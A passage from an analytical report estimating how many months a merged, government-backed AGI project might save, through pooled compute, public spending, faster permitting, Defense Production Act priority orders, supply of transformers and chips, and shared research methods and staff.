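| OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 2.0 | 6 | 5 | 3½ |
| All five developers | 3.5 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Berg and Ho's middle value | 4.5 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
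| All AI chips in the United States | 6.6 | 16 | 14 | 9 |

The scenario in the last row would require far more than a merger of AI companies, because the project would also have to take chips used by profitable businesses and their customers. Google says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements.

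Even the smaller mergers would involve companies other than the developers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that merged OpenAI with Anthropic would mostly acquire contracts to rent chips. If it also wanted DeepMind's chips, it would have to agree with Google on which of Google's chips belonged to DeepMind.

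All these figures compare the project with the company that has the most compute, but another company might reach AGI first, and a smaller leader would gain more from a merger. If Anthropic would otherwise have been first, merging all five companies would give it 5.1 times its former compute, which is worth 14 months, or eight months in effective compute.

The developers' shares are also changing quickly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. SpaceXAI has agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Such deals bring chips together without a government project, so a merger would add less. If only two equally large companies remained, merging them would save six months, or a little over three months in effective compute.

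China has much less compute to merge. About 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, including chips that China makes itself. On the same assumptions as for the United States, that would be around 1.6 million working H100-equivalents, slightly less than OpenAI alone uses. A Chinese project could also rent more compute abroad.

### What a company does with its chips

In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between inference (running finished models for users) and research and development. A merged project that kept all its customers would therefore have perhaps half its chips for building better models. This does not lower the multiple of 3.5 if the other companies split their chips similarly, because each of them also has only part of its chips free for research.

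A project that stopped serving customers could roughly double its research compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would put the project another six months ahead. But customers, including OpenAI's around one billion users, bring in money that helps pay for the chips. The public budget would have to replace that income.

The final training run, which produces the released model, takes a small part of a company's research budget. Aigazine gives Epoch AI's breakdown of the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024: about $2 billion for inference and $5 billion for research and development. The final run of GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million, and the final runs of other models cost $80 million. Nearly all the rest, about $4.5 billion, went to basic research, experiments and unreleased models. Epoch AI inferred the cost of the final runs from the released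 models, so the division is approximate.

On these figures, GPT-4.5's final run used about 6% of the year's compute budget, enough to pay for all of OpenAI's chips for three weeks. Berg and Ho's run would use every chip for 100 days, or 27% of a year. This difference accounts for much of the second year in their two-year claim.

Final runs are also a small share of research spending at Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers with much smaller budgets. Epoch AI suggests that companies at the frontier have particular reason to spend heavily on experiments, because they have to choose among many plausible lines of research. Spending figures overstate how many calculations the experiments involve, since experiments use the chips less fully than final runs do.

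OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, although the company's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks that a larger run would have taken longer, and that OpenAI probably decided against it because of market pressure. A merged project with fewer competitors might accept a longer run. If it behaved like OpenAI, though, most of its extra chips would go to experiments, and the formula would be much less reliable. Predicting how much sooner researchers would find a better method with 3.5 times as many experiments is much harder than calculating how much larger a training run could be with 3.5 times the chips.

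### Whether the chips can work together

Adding up H100-equivalents assumes that chips of different makes are interchangeable. Epoch AI warns that the unit is imperfect because it is based on paper specifications, and actual performance can differ. The differences matter most for Google, which holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that about three quarters of Google's share consists of TPUs, which Google designs itself, while the other large cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia.

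Engineers must adapt their programs to each type of chip. In an ordinary training run, the chips must also exchange results repeatedly, so fast ones may sit idle waiting for slow ones. If the main run could not use any of DeepMind's chips, the merger of all five developers would have 4.5 million H100-equivalents for that run. That is 2.6 times OpenAI's total, or about eight months of growth at a fourfold annual rate.

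The loss could be smaller in practice, because a project also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments. It could use the TPUs for those tasks and train on the Nvidia chips. At least one developer would bring experience with a mixture, since Anthropic already uses both kinds along with Amazon's Trainium chips. The Trainium chips at one site in Indiana provided about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

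The chips are also far apart. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, which together hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The largest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a planned expansion to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents. It would take about 19 sites of that size to hold the 27 million H100-equivalents in Berg and Ho's calculation.

Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But in *Largest AI Data Center*, it expects no site to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. If a training run had to stay on one site, a merger would not at first allow a larger run, because one company already controls the largest site. For a larger run, the project would have to use several sites or build a bigger one. Brundage suggests that his joint project could distribute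 certain training runs over several data centres. Experiments and serving customers are easier to spread out, because each job is small enough to run at one site.

Brundage observes that each frontier company has much less than half of the relevant compute, so pooling could make the joint project's models substantially more capable. He adds that capability may grow by a smaller factor than compute. The formula partly accounts for this because it calculates how long the leading company would have taken to obtain 3.5 times the compute on its own, and those extra chips would have brought diminishing returns too.

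The formula leaves out waste. If the project lost a fifth of its pooled capacity to unsuitable chips, slow connections and idle time, the multiple for all five developers would fall from 3.5 to 2.8, and the saving from 11 months to nine.

### The end-2027 figure now

Berg and Ho's forecast of 27 million H100-equivalents in the United States by the end of 2027 now looks low. The country's share of the chips sold was already about 14 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock tripled that year, and Epoch AI's latest figure for annual growth is 2.6-fold. Two more years at that rate would bring the American stock to about 97 million, of which about 76 million would be running if installation took three months. Under Berg and Ho's utilisation assumptions, those running chips could deliver about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, two and a half times the headline figure.

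The growth may slow. Epoch AI finds some signs that it has been slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant, and the figures do not include Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Rubin. Even if the stock only doubled each year, the American chips could deliver about 3.3 × 10^29 FLOP. Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan could upset either projection, because Nvidia might be unable to supply the hardware.

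Berg and Ho's estimate is out of date partly because they assumed that computing per dollar would improve by only 30% a year. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 provided about 2.3 times as much computing per dollar as the H100 in late 2025. Company spending has also grown, and worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about four times the Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year. A government that spent that budget on chips would now have far fewer than the private companies, unless it also took over theirs.

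Although the largest possible training run has grown, merging would probably save less time than before. If the American stock of computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and OpenAI's continues to quadruple each year, the country will have 2.8 times as much as OpenAI at the end of 2027, down from 6.6 times at the end of 2025. Taking over all the country's chips would then save about nine months, or five in effective compute, compared with 16 and nine at the end of 2025. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 implies slightly slower growth. If its data centres reach 12 gigawatts by the end of that year and chips become 40% more energy-efficient annually, the country would have about 3.6 times OpenAI's computing power, and merging would save closer to a year.

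## Public money, priority orders and faster construction

Merging companies' computers does not create new chips. A government that wanted more chips sooner could pay for them, lift the rules that delay construction, or order suppliers to serve the project first, none of which requires a merger. The American and international proposals mention at least eight such measures, each of which addresses a lack of money, permission or physical goods.

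| Lever | Who names it | Obstacle it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Large appropriations by Congress | *Situational Awareness* | Money |
| Multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies | The U.S.-China Commission | Money |
| Promises to buy chips years ahead | Forethought | Money, and through it supply |
| Waived environmental rules and easier zoning | Forethought | Permission |
| Newly commissioned power plants | Forethought | Supply |
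| Electricity redirected from other users | Forethought; Berg and Ho | Supply |
| Priority orders under the Defense Production Act | The Commission; Berg and Ho | Supply |
| Persuading chipmakers and their suppliers to expand | Forethought | Supply |

A measure such as public funding or a priority order saves time only if it addresses whatever is holding up construction. If a finished data centre is waiting for a transformer, another billion dollars for chips will not bring it online any sooner.

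### How much public money would add

Berg and Ho estimate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be $122 billion a year today, half their Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion. Private companies have since passed both figures. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, and they spent more than $210 billion of it between July and September. Their yearly total is about 2.4% of GDP on Berg and Ho's scale, or three times the Apollo-sized budget.

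Some of this money is not spent on AI, and some goes to sites outside the United States. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for only about two thirds of the company's investment in the third quarter. But International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, citing figures from the New York Times, reports that most of the four companies' spending is going to AI. Even if only 60% of their spending paid for American AI, that would be about $440 billion, nearly twice the Apollo figure.

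The same public budget therefore saves less time than it once did. Suppose a government added $244 billion a year to what the four companies spend, that each public dollar bought as many chips as a private one, and that compute was growing fourfold a year anyway.

| Year | Investment by the four companies | Increase from an extra $244 billion | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $250 billion | 98% | 6 months |
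| 2026 | About $730 billion | 33% | 2½ months |
| 2027, if Fitzgerald's forecast is right | About $1 trillion | 24% | 2 months |

These savings are upper estimates, because the chips bought in one year are only some of those in use. The savings shrink by almost half when measured in effective compute.

Aschenbrenner's forecast that Congress would "appropriate trillions for chips and power" dates from 2024, when the four companies were investing a quarter of a trillion dollars a year. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a TrendForce forecast that nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, will invest over $1.5 trillion in 2027. SpaceX alone plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres that year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. This is more than Berg and Ho's Apollo budget, though SpaceX may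 not carry out the plan. Anyone assessing a claim of acceleration from 2024 or 2025 has to subtract all this private money before crediting the government with any time saved.

The sum would have a much larger effect if one developer received all of it, since an extra $244 billion would be about five times OpenAI's compute budget for 2026. But chip factories cannot suddenly produce several times as many chips, so most of the extra chips would be ones that other companies had meant to buy. Public money would then concentrate existing supply in one project, much as a merger would, while also driving up chip prices. Berg and Ho acknowledge that their estimate leaves out these price effects.

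Limited supply already seems to be restricting what money can buy. In October, Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, Fitzgerald reports. Earlier in the year, Meta attributed an increase in its own spending forecast partly to rising component prices, so part of the increase pays for the same equipment at a higher price.

Forethought's international project would fund training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. At fourfold growth that is worth nine and a half or 20 months, and Forethought accepts that it would bring AGI forward. It also warns that the chance to do this may soon pass, since it expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a government may struggle to find even that sum, let alone ten times as much. (The figure is presumably the price of the whole cluster,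 since the Oxford blueprint expects a single run to cost far less.)

### If private investment falls

Public money would matter more if private investment slumped. Five large technology companies (the four above and Oracle) spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in as cash, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the largest AI investors to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to invest more.

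A slump is far from certain. PYMNTS points out that borrowing does not by itself show financial strain, and none of the 180 technology executives it surveyed between May and July planned to cut their AI budgets. But if the four companies did cut their investment by a third, an Apollo-sized budget would almost exactly replace the lost money. Progress would then be faster than in a slump without the project, but no faster than it is now.

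Promises to buy chips in advance would work similarly. Forethought suggests that a government could commit to buying a very large number at a future date, which would reduce uncertainty for Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. Private buyers now do much of this themselves. Alphabet, Google's parent, had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* puts the commitments of five large companies at about $1.9 trillion in purchases and $1.3 trillion in leases. These totals overstate the orders for chips because they include content licences and consumer hardware, and some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years.

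A government could still guarantee suppliers that it would buy the chips if the AI companies ran out of money, which these contracts may not do. A manufacturer that must decide in 2027 whether to build a factory for the 2030s might value that guarantee highly.

### Permission to build

Governments' most distinctive advantage is in permitting, because no company can waive a law, and waiving one costs the Treasury very little. Forethought expects a state to get around environmental and zoning restrictions more easily than companies can, but it does not estimate how many months of delay these now cause. The delays are serious enough that developers are trying to avoid the public grid. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that off-grid power may ease some permitting, grid-connection and transmission constraints.

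Suppose faster approval took four months off the construction of every new data centre. Each site would open four months earlier, but the number opening each year would not increase. The project would get all of this one-off gain only if the chips and electrical equipment also arrived four months sooner.

The federal government does not control every permit, and its money does not always overcome local resistance. In October 2026 it announced $42 million to help complete the Constitution Pipeline, which would carry natural gas 125 miles from Pennsylvania to New York. The project had stalled for years, and New York officials opposed it.

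Forethought also mentions mandatory redirection of energy supply. Governments can also redirect electricity away from data centres. That October, the US issued an emergency order to prevent blackouts. It lets a distributor tell very large users to switch to back-up power if necessary, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). An AGI project would need its data centres to have priority instead, which would be hard to defend to households during a heatwave.

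### Berg and Ho's 7.4 gigawatts

Berg and Ho's optimism about electricity depends on an estimate that is probably much too low. They calculate that the 27 million H100-equivalents in their project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7. They start with a server with eight H100 chips, which requires 10,200 watts, or 1,275 per chip. They add 10% for cooling and other overheads and assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year. They also list a utilisation of 0.4 as an assumption.

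Without any gain in efficiency, 27 million chips would need

27 million × 1,275 watts × 1.1 ≈ 38 gigawatts

Efficiency alone would bring this down to 7.4 only if the average chip in the project were about five times as efficient as an H100. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, that takes nearly five years. The H100 came out in 2022, so chips would not reach that level until 2027, and the project would contain many older ones. Berg and Ho almost certainly also multiplied the electricity by 0.4. The average chip would then have to be only twice as efficient as an H100, which fits a stock of chips bought over several years.

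That step is a mistake. Utilisation measures how much of a chip's theoretical arithmetic goes into training. A chip that achieves 40% spends much of its time moving data or waiting for other chips, while still drawing power. Without the utilisation factor, the project needs 7.4 ÷ 0.4 = 18.5 gigawatts. Servers seldom draw their full rated power, but even at 80% of the rating the project would use nearly 15 gigawatts.

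The correction weakens each of the solutions that Berg and Ho offer for a single site.

| Solution | If the project needs 7.4 GW | If it needs 18.5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 8.8 GW of newly planned gas plants due in 2027 | Enough, with some to spare | Less than half |
| About 10 GW of generation in one small region, which has historical precedent | Within the precedent | Nearly twice the precedent |
| Expanding the planned site in Abilene from 3.4 GW | Under 3% of Texas's generating capacity | About 10% |
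| Expanding the planned site in Homer City from 4.5 GW | 6% of Pennsylvania's generating capacity | 29% |

Berg and Ho write that residents would barely notice if the government took power from plants near one of these sites, because other plants could make up the difference. That is believable at 3% or 6%, but taking 29% of Pennsylvania's capacity would cause serious shortages unless neighbouring states could replace it. Cost is a smaller problem. Berg and Ho estimate that the gas plants would cost $8 billion, and even two and a half times that would be 8% of one year of an Apollo-sized budget.

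Construction time is harder to reduce with money. An earlier Epoch AI report found that power plants of more than three gigawatts have taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho expect government backing to shorten this considerably, and cite a very large gas project in Egypt as evidence that rapid construction is possible. They do not say how many months a government would save, and they concede that builders can speed up power supply less than other parts of a cluster, such as the computer halls that xAI put up in just over four months for its first Colossus.

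For comparison, Colossus 2 would draw just under one gigawatt at the corrected rate, even after its planned expansion.

But the project could be spread across many sites. Berg and Ho chose a single site because it is the hardest case, and the chips that companies already run have a power supply. S&P Global puts the demand of all American data centres at 62 gigawatts in March 2026 and expects 152 by 2030, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Ameryka chce wygrać wyścig o AI*. The corrected 18.5 gigawatts is 30% of the March 2026 demand, and about a year of the expected growth. If engineers can train one model across many sites, electricity limits how quickly the country can add chips but hardly affects a project that takes over existing ones.

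### What the Defense Production Act can do

Berg and Ho would use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put the project's orders for power plants ahead of everyone else's and to requisition electricity from existing plants. The act does provide for priority orders, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains.

Berg and Ho state that the act allows the government to requisition resources for energy generation, but Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953. The government can still use the act to allocate scarce goods, and other emergency laws might help, but a plan that depends on seizing power plants would need a firmer legal basis than Berg and Ho give.

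The act is also less permanent than a multiyear project would need. Most of its powers lapsed for ten months in 1990 and 1991, and again in the autumn of 2025. Congress then extended them only to 30 September 2026. A bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would add five years but also set conditions that could limit when a president may issue priority orders.

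The federal government already uses the act for energy on a small scale. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund, about what the four technology companies invest in half a day. Up to $425 million will upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants, and up to $50 million will go to a two-year project that should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. Carrying 18.5 gigawatts would take about 64 projects of that size. Congress did not create the fund for AGI, and a determined government could spend far more, but the two years needed to add 290 megawatts suggest that public orders do not make construction fast.

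Roll Call also found that several of the grants supported projects that Republican lawmakers favoured, some of them in contested districts shortly before the midterm elections. If an AGI project's power stations were sited to win votes, the project would lose some of the time that public money had saved.

Such measures can take months to arrange. In June 2026, during the war with Iran, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to help increase the supply of munitions. The measure allows defence companies and the government to make voluntary agreements about production problems. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said he had been working on such an agreement since around September, about nine months before the formal process could start, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. A priority rating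 is quicker because it applies to a particular order, but the supplier still has to make the goods.

### Transformers and other electrical equipment

A priority order changes who gets a scarce product first, and how much time this saves depends on which buyers the project moves ahead of. If they are other AI developers, the country has no more AI computing power than before. AI as a whole gains when the project moves ahead of utilities, factories or housebuilders, which then wait longer.

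A priority order could help data centres get transformers, which convert the grid's voltage to one they can use. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that supply falls short of demand in 2026 by about 15% for power transformers and about 8% for substation equipment. If the transformer shortage fell evenly on all buyers and were the only thing holding data centres back, an order that gave them every transformer they asked for would increase their supply by 18%, saving about a month and a half at fourfold annual growth. It could help more with the largest transformers, where the shortage is worst.

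Companies are already paying a great deal to get transformers sooner. Rzeczpospolita reports that Hitachi Energy moved two transformers, each weighing more than 80 tonnes, from its factory in Łódź to Warsaw and flew them to Chicago on an Antonov An-124 for an American data centre. A public project could pay for more flights, but only if a factory had transformers to ship.

Building power plants next to the data centres would not solve the problem either. RAND finds that off-grid systems use many of the same vulnerable components as the public grid. In its scenarios, disruptions to important grid components would reduce the new capacity available by 2030 by 7 to 31%.

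The government itself could cause one such disruption. China supplies up to 30% of American imports of some types of transformers and switchgear, and over 40% of the batteries. In August 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the Energy Department block foreign-made grid equipment if it finds a security risk. National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* predicts closer scrutiny of projects that serve AI data centres. The order does not ban all foreign equipment, and it may prevent the kind of sabotage the Harrises fear, but each rejected transformer will lengthen the queue for the others.

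### Chips and memory

The supply of advanced chips is still growing quickly. Oracle delivered more than 300,000 graphics processors to customers in its latest quarter, nearly three times as many as in the last quarter of its previous financial year. A government would have to speed up an industry whose customers are already pushing it to expand as fast as they can.

The US government's power over the chip industry is limited because the crucial factories are mostly abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processors and feeds them data. An American priority order could require Nvidia to serve the project before its other customers,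 but it could not force TSMC's factories in Taiwan to make more chips or SK Hynix to make more memory.

An international project would have an advantage here. Forethought wants the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany among the founding members for their place in the chip supply chain, and it thinks the project could convince ASML and TSMC to expand. But it leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope of making China more willing to join, so the project would have to negotiate with TSMC, the most important manufacturer, as an outsider.

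Memory may be somewhat easier to obtain than processors, because its manufacturers can convert part of their production of ordinary memory for phones and computers. Large increases in either require new factories. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and started volume production there at the end of 2024, about four and a half years later, even though the American government had offered large subsidies. TSMC builds faster in Taiwan, but on the Arizona timetable, a factory that a government ordered in January 2027 would deliver its first chips in mid-2031.

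## Pooling researchers and secret methods

New chip factories take years to build, but researchers who joined one project could share what they know within weeks. Competing companies hide their best methods, so one may be paying to solve a problem that another has already solved. A merged team would know more than any single company and could avoid duplicating work.

### What one company knows and another does not

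Brundage offers the most direct evidence, writing that new capabilities published by one AI company "seem to somewhat frequently surprise" people at the others. He infers that the companies' insights overlap only partly, so a project would gain by combining them. This is one of his three reasons for expecting AI to advance faster once the joint project he proposes starts to pool capabilities, and the other two concern computing power.

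Brundage worked at OpenAI, so his impression carries some weight, but he does not count the surprises or estimate how much time they are worth. Engineers may also be surprised by a rival's model and still quickly guess how it works. And the surprise comes because the rival has just published, so the secret has already begun to lose its value.

He also makes a simpler argument, comparing AI today to a world in which each building is made by one person who lacks the time and expertise to do it well. A group would obviously build better, but each leading developer is already a large group, and a second team of specialists adds less than the first did.

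Two models from the summer of 2025 are better evidence that some companies know things others do not. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 and xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, scored 147.1. Yet Grok 4 used about 7.6 times as much training compute by Epoch AI's figures, which rest on estimates for both models that Epoch AI marks as speculative. If those estimates are roughly right, OpenAI's methods would have given xAI the equivalent of about ten months' growth in effective compute, assuming it grows twelvefold a year.

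A merger of the two would not necessarily have brought AGI ten months closer. How much sooner the first AGI arrived would depend on how much the leading company gained, and OpenAI had little to learn from a rival that needed more computing power to get a lower score. Pooling methods would help the leader most if another company had better methods but fewer chips.

### How long a secret lasts

If one company's secrets were worth years, that company should stay ahead for years. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but no later model has led for nearly as long. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. It was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

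The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but many of those changes were one OpenAI model replacing another. Counted by company, the lead changed about eight times, and OpenAI's stretches in the lead were much longer than seven weeks.

| Company with the highest-scoring model | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | 12 weeks |
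| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | 28 weeks |
| Google | March to April 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | 31 weeks |
| Google | November to December 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | December 2025 to at least June 2026 | over 26 weeks |

Some of these changes may be statistical noise, because Epoch AI counts even the smallest increase in the score. The news site ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, but Epoch AI's analysis of the leads puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3. The ranking also depends on the choice of tests. On a different index, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first in September and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second.

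Companies' secrets could be valuable even if the lead on the index changes often. Suppose three companies each have a different secret worth six months of progress. They would be level on the index, but each would gain a year by learning the other two secrets. The gain is smaller when rivals can quickly work out a new method for themselves.

OpenAI took the lead in September 2024 with the first reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Anthropic released a reasoning model the following February, and Google's reached the top of the index in March. A very important method therefore gave OpenAI an advantage of about six months.

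If a six-month lag is typical, pooling would give a company its rivals' newest methods up to six months early. At threefold algorithmic progress a year, six months of progress makes algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that gain would save a little under three months. The leading company would save less, because it already has its own discoveries.

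*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure that implies slightly slower progress. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, had fallen 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the time saved would be about two and a half months.

These estimates could be too low, since the index covers only models that companies have released or let others test, and a company may keep a method secret for a year before using it in a product. Rivals also sometimes need much longer than six months to catch up, as they did with GPT-4, though part of GPT-4's lead may have come from computing power. Still, the record since 2024 fits a gain of a few months from sharing what the companies already know, and is hard to reconcile with a gain of years.

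### Work that nobody would have to repeat

The index cannot show how much future work a merged project would save. Each company writes its own training software, cleans its own data and runs its own experiments. If four companies were about to test the same idea, a merged project could test it once, perhaps repeat the test as a check, and move the other researchers to other work.

An equation that Cunningham and colleagues take from the economist Charles Jones helps to estimate the effect:

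yearly improvement in algorithms = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

*L* is the amount of research work and *A* is how efficient the algorithms already are. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, partly because some duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, progress becomes harder as researchers use up the easier ideas.

If a merged project had four times as many researchers as the leading company, and enough chips for their experiments, a λ of 0.5 would mean that algorithms at first improved twice as fast. They would become nine times as efficient in a year instead of three, and the extra factor of three would save about five months. With λ at 0.25, the first year would save only about two months. Both values of λ are illustrative. Much of this gain would overlap with the benefit of merging computers, because the extra experiments would use the same chips.

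The project could not keep saving five months every year. In this model, the long-run growth rate depends on how fast the research staff grows, and a merger increases the staff only once. Improving algorithms faster would bring the project to the harder problems sooner, and its pace would gradually return to what it had been. Avoiding duplication would therefore also be a one-off gain, though it would take several years to arrive in full.

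### The case for separate teams

Some apparent duplication is useful because nobody knows which approach will lead to AGI, and companies that hide their work from each other are less likely to make the same mistake. Competition also makes it easier to see when an approach has failed. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 133.0 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3, released the same month, scored 147.1, a difference of about a year at the recent pace of progress. Meta then set up a new laboratory, and a year later its Muse Spark was only about three months behind the leader. If Meta had been the only developer, Llama 4 might have looked like the best anyone could do.

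Meta had plenty of chips, so its trouble in 2025 probably had more to do with how it used them. A developer's pace depends on thousands of ordinary decisions about whom to hire and promote, which data to collect and when to abandon a training run. A badly run project could waste several times the computing power of a good one.

With several companies, the best-run one can also reach AGI sooner than a typical company would. Suppose the speeds of five companies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20%. The fastest of the five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or 23% faster than a typical company. If a typical company needed five more years to reach AGI, the fastest would need about four years and one month. A merged project with average management would have to make up 11 months to draw level, which is as much time as it would save on training by combining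 the chips of all five developers. The 20% is invented, but the example shows that ordinary differences in management could cancel the benefit of a merger.

A government could try to avoid this loss by putting the best company's managers in charge, but it would have to know which company was best. Anthropic led the index in August 2024, OpenAI led it that December, and Google led it for a couple of weeks the following April.

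A single project can also pursue several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project used three methods of enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, and Forethought thinks teams inside a merged AGI project might still race each other. But the more rival teams the project keeps, the less duplicated work it eliminates. It would do best if its teams shared every result but chose independently what to try next, which is difficult when they report to the same director and compete for the same budget.

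Governments have seldom needed to merge an industry to benefit from it. Modern armed forces depend on steel, electricity and computers, and private companies developed much of that technology. Governments bought the products and kept only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments controlled almost the whole process. If AGI were used mainly in thousands of other products, as electricity is, governments could leave the general research to competing companies. The comparison with electricity is weaker if a thief could get a complete AGI by copying one file, since there would be no secret last step to protect.

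Brundage suggests a trial in which different teams within his proposed project would guard different algorithmic secrets, so that a defector could not take them all to a rival. He admits that this might cause cultural problems. It would also give up part of the gain from pooling.

### Would the researchers join?

A government can take over a company's data centres, but it cannot easily make the staff stay and do their best work. Leading researchers have attractive alternatives. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 independent AI laboratories founded in two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product. Safe Superintelligence, whose founder Ilya Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist, raised $1 billion within four months of its launch and has now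 raised $8 billion in total.

Investors are evidently willing to pay well-known researchers to work on long-term ideas without much supervision. A government project would offer many of them less money and freedom, and might require them to move to a guarded site. Those who left could start competitors, unless the law forbade it. If λ is 0.5, losing a fifth of the researchers would slow the project's work on algorithms by about 11%, and by more if the best people left first.

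If the project controlled most of the country's AI chips, researchers who wanted to train the largest models would have to join it. A sense of national emergency might also persuade people to accept conditions they would normally refuse, as it did at Los Alamos.

Some researchers might join because they dislike the current competition. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that rivalry makes it harder to put safety first and called for more coordination between companies and governments. A cautious joint project might appeal to someone with his views, but one meant to beat China to superintelligence probably would not.

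The United States has not yet tested this kind of pooling. According to Panamericana's *Trump crea la “Fuerza de la Superinteligencia”*, Trump's Super Intelligence Force is a federal coordinating committee, though its leaders include the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the civil service.

### When AI systems do the research

Recruitment will matter less if AI systems take over more of the research. A project could then add workers by running more copies of a model, and pooling chips would become more important than pooling people. Cunningham and colleagues warn that human researchers could still hold progress back if AI systems lacked "taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. A few dozen people with good judgement might then become even more valuable, and a merger that drove them away would set the project back.

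AI research also creates a feedback loop, in which better models help to produce still better ones. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without additional staff or chips only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the first coding agents appeared. They think the effect has been growing, and do not rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

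Sharing methods might itself help AI research cross the threshold above which gains grow from one round of improvement to the next. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models several laboratories that learn from one another. He calculates how much further improvement each unit of gain in research ability produces in the next round, after allowing for the problems becoming harder. Gains grow if this ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

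For two identical laboratories, gains grow over time if what each gains from its own improvements plus what it gains from the other's is more than 1, and fade if the total is less than 1. If these are 0.7 and 0.2, the total is 0.9 and gains fade. If a merger doubled the exchange to 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and gains would grow, which neither laboratory could have achieved alone.

In Burtsev's simplest model, adding chips or researchers speeds up progress but does not change whether gains grow or fade. Sharing methods can change that, so pooling knowledge is the only route that might raise the growth rate for longer than a one-off gain would, at least until the remaining problems become too hard.

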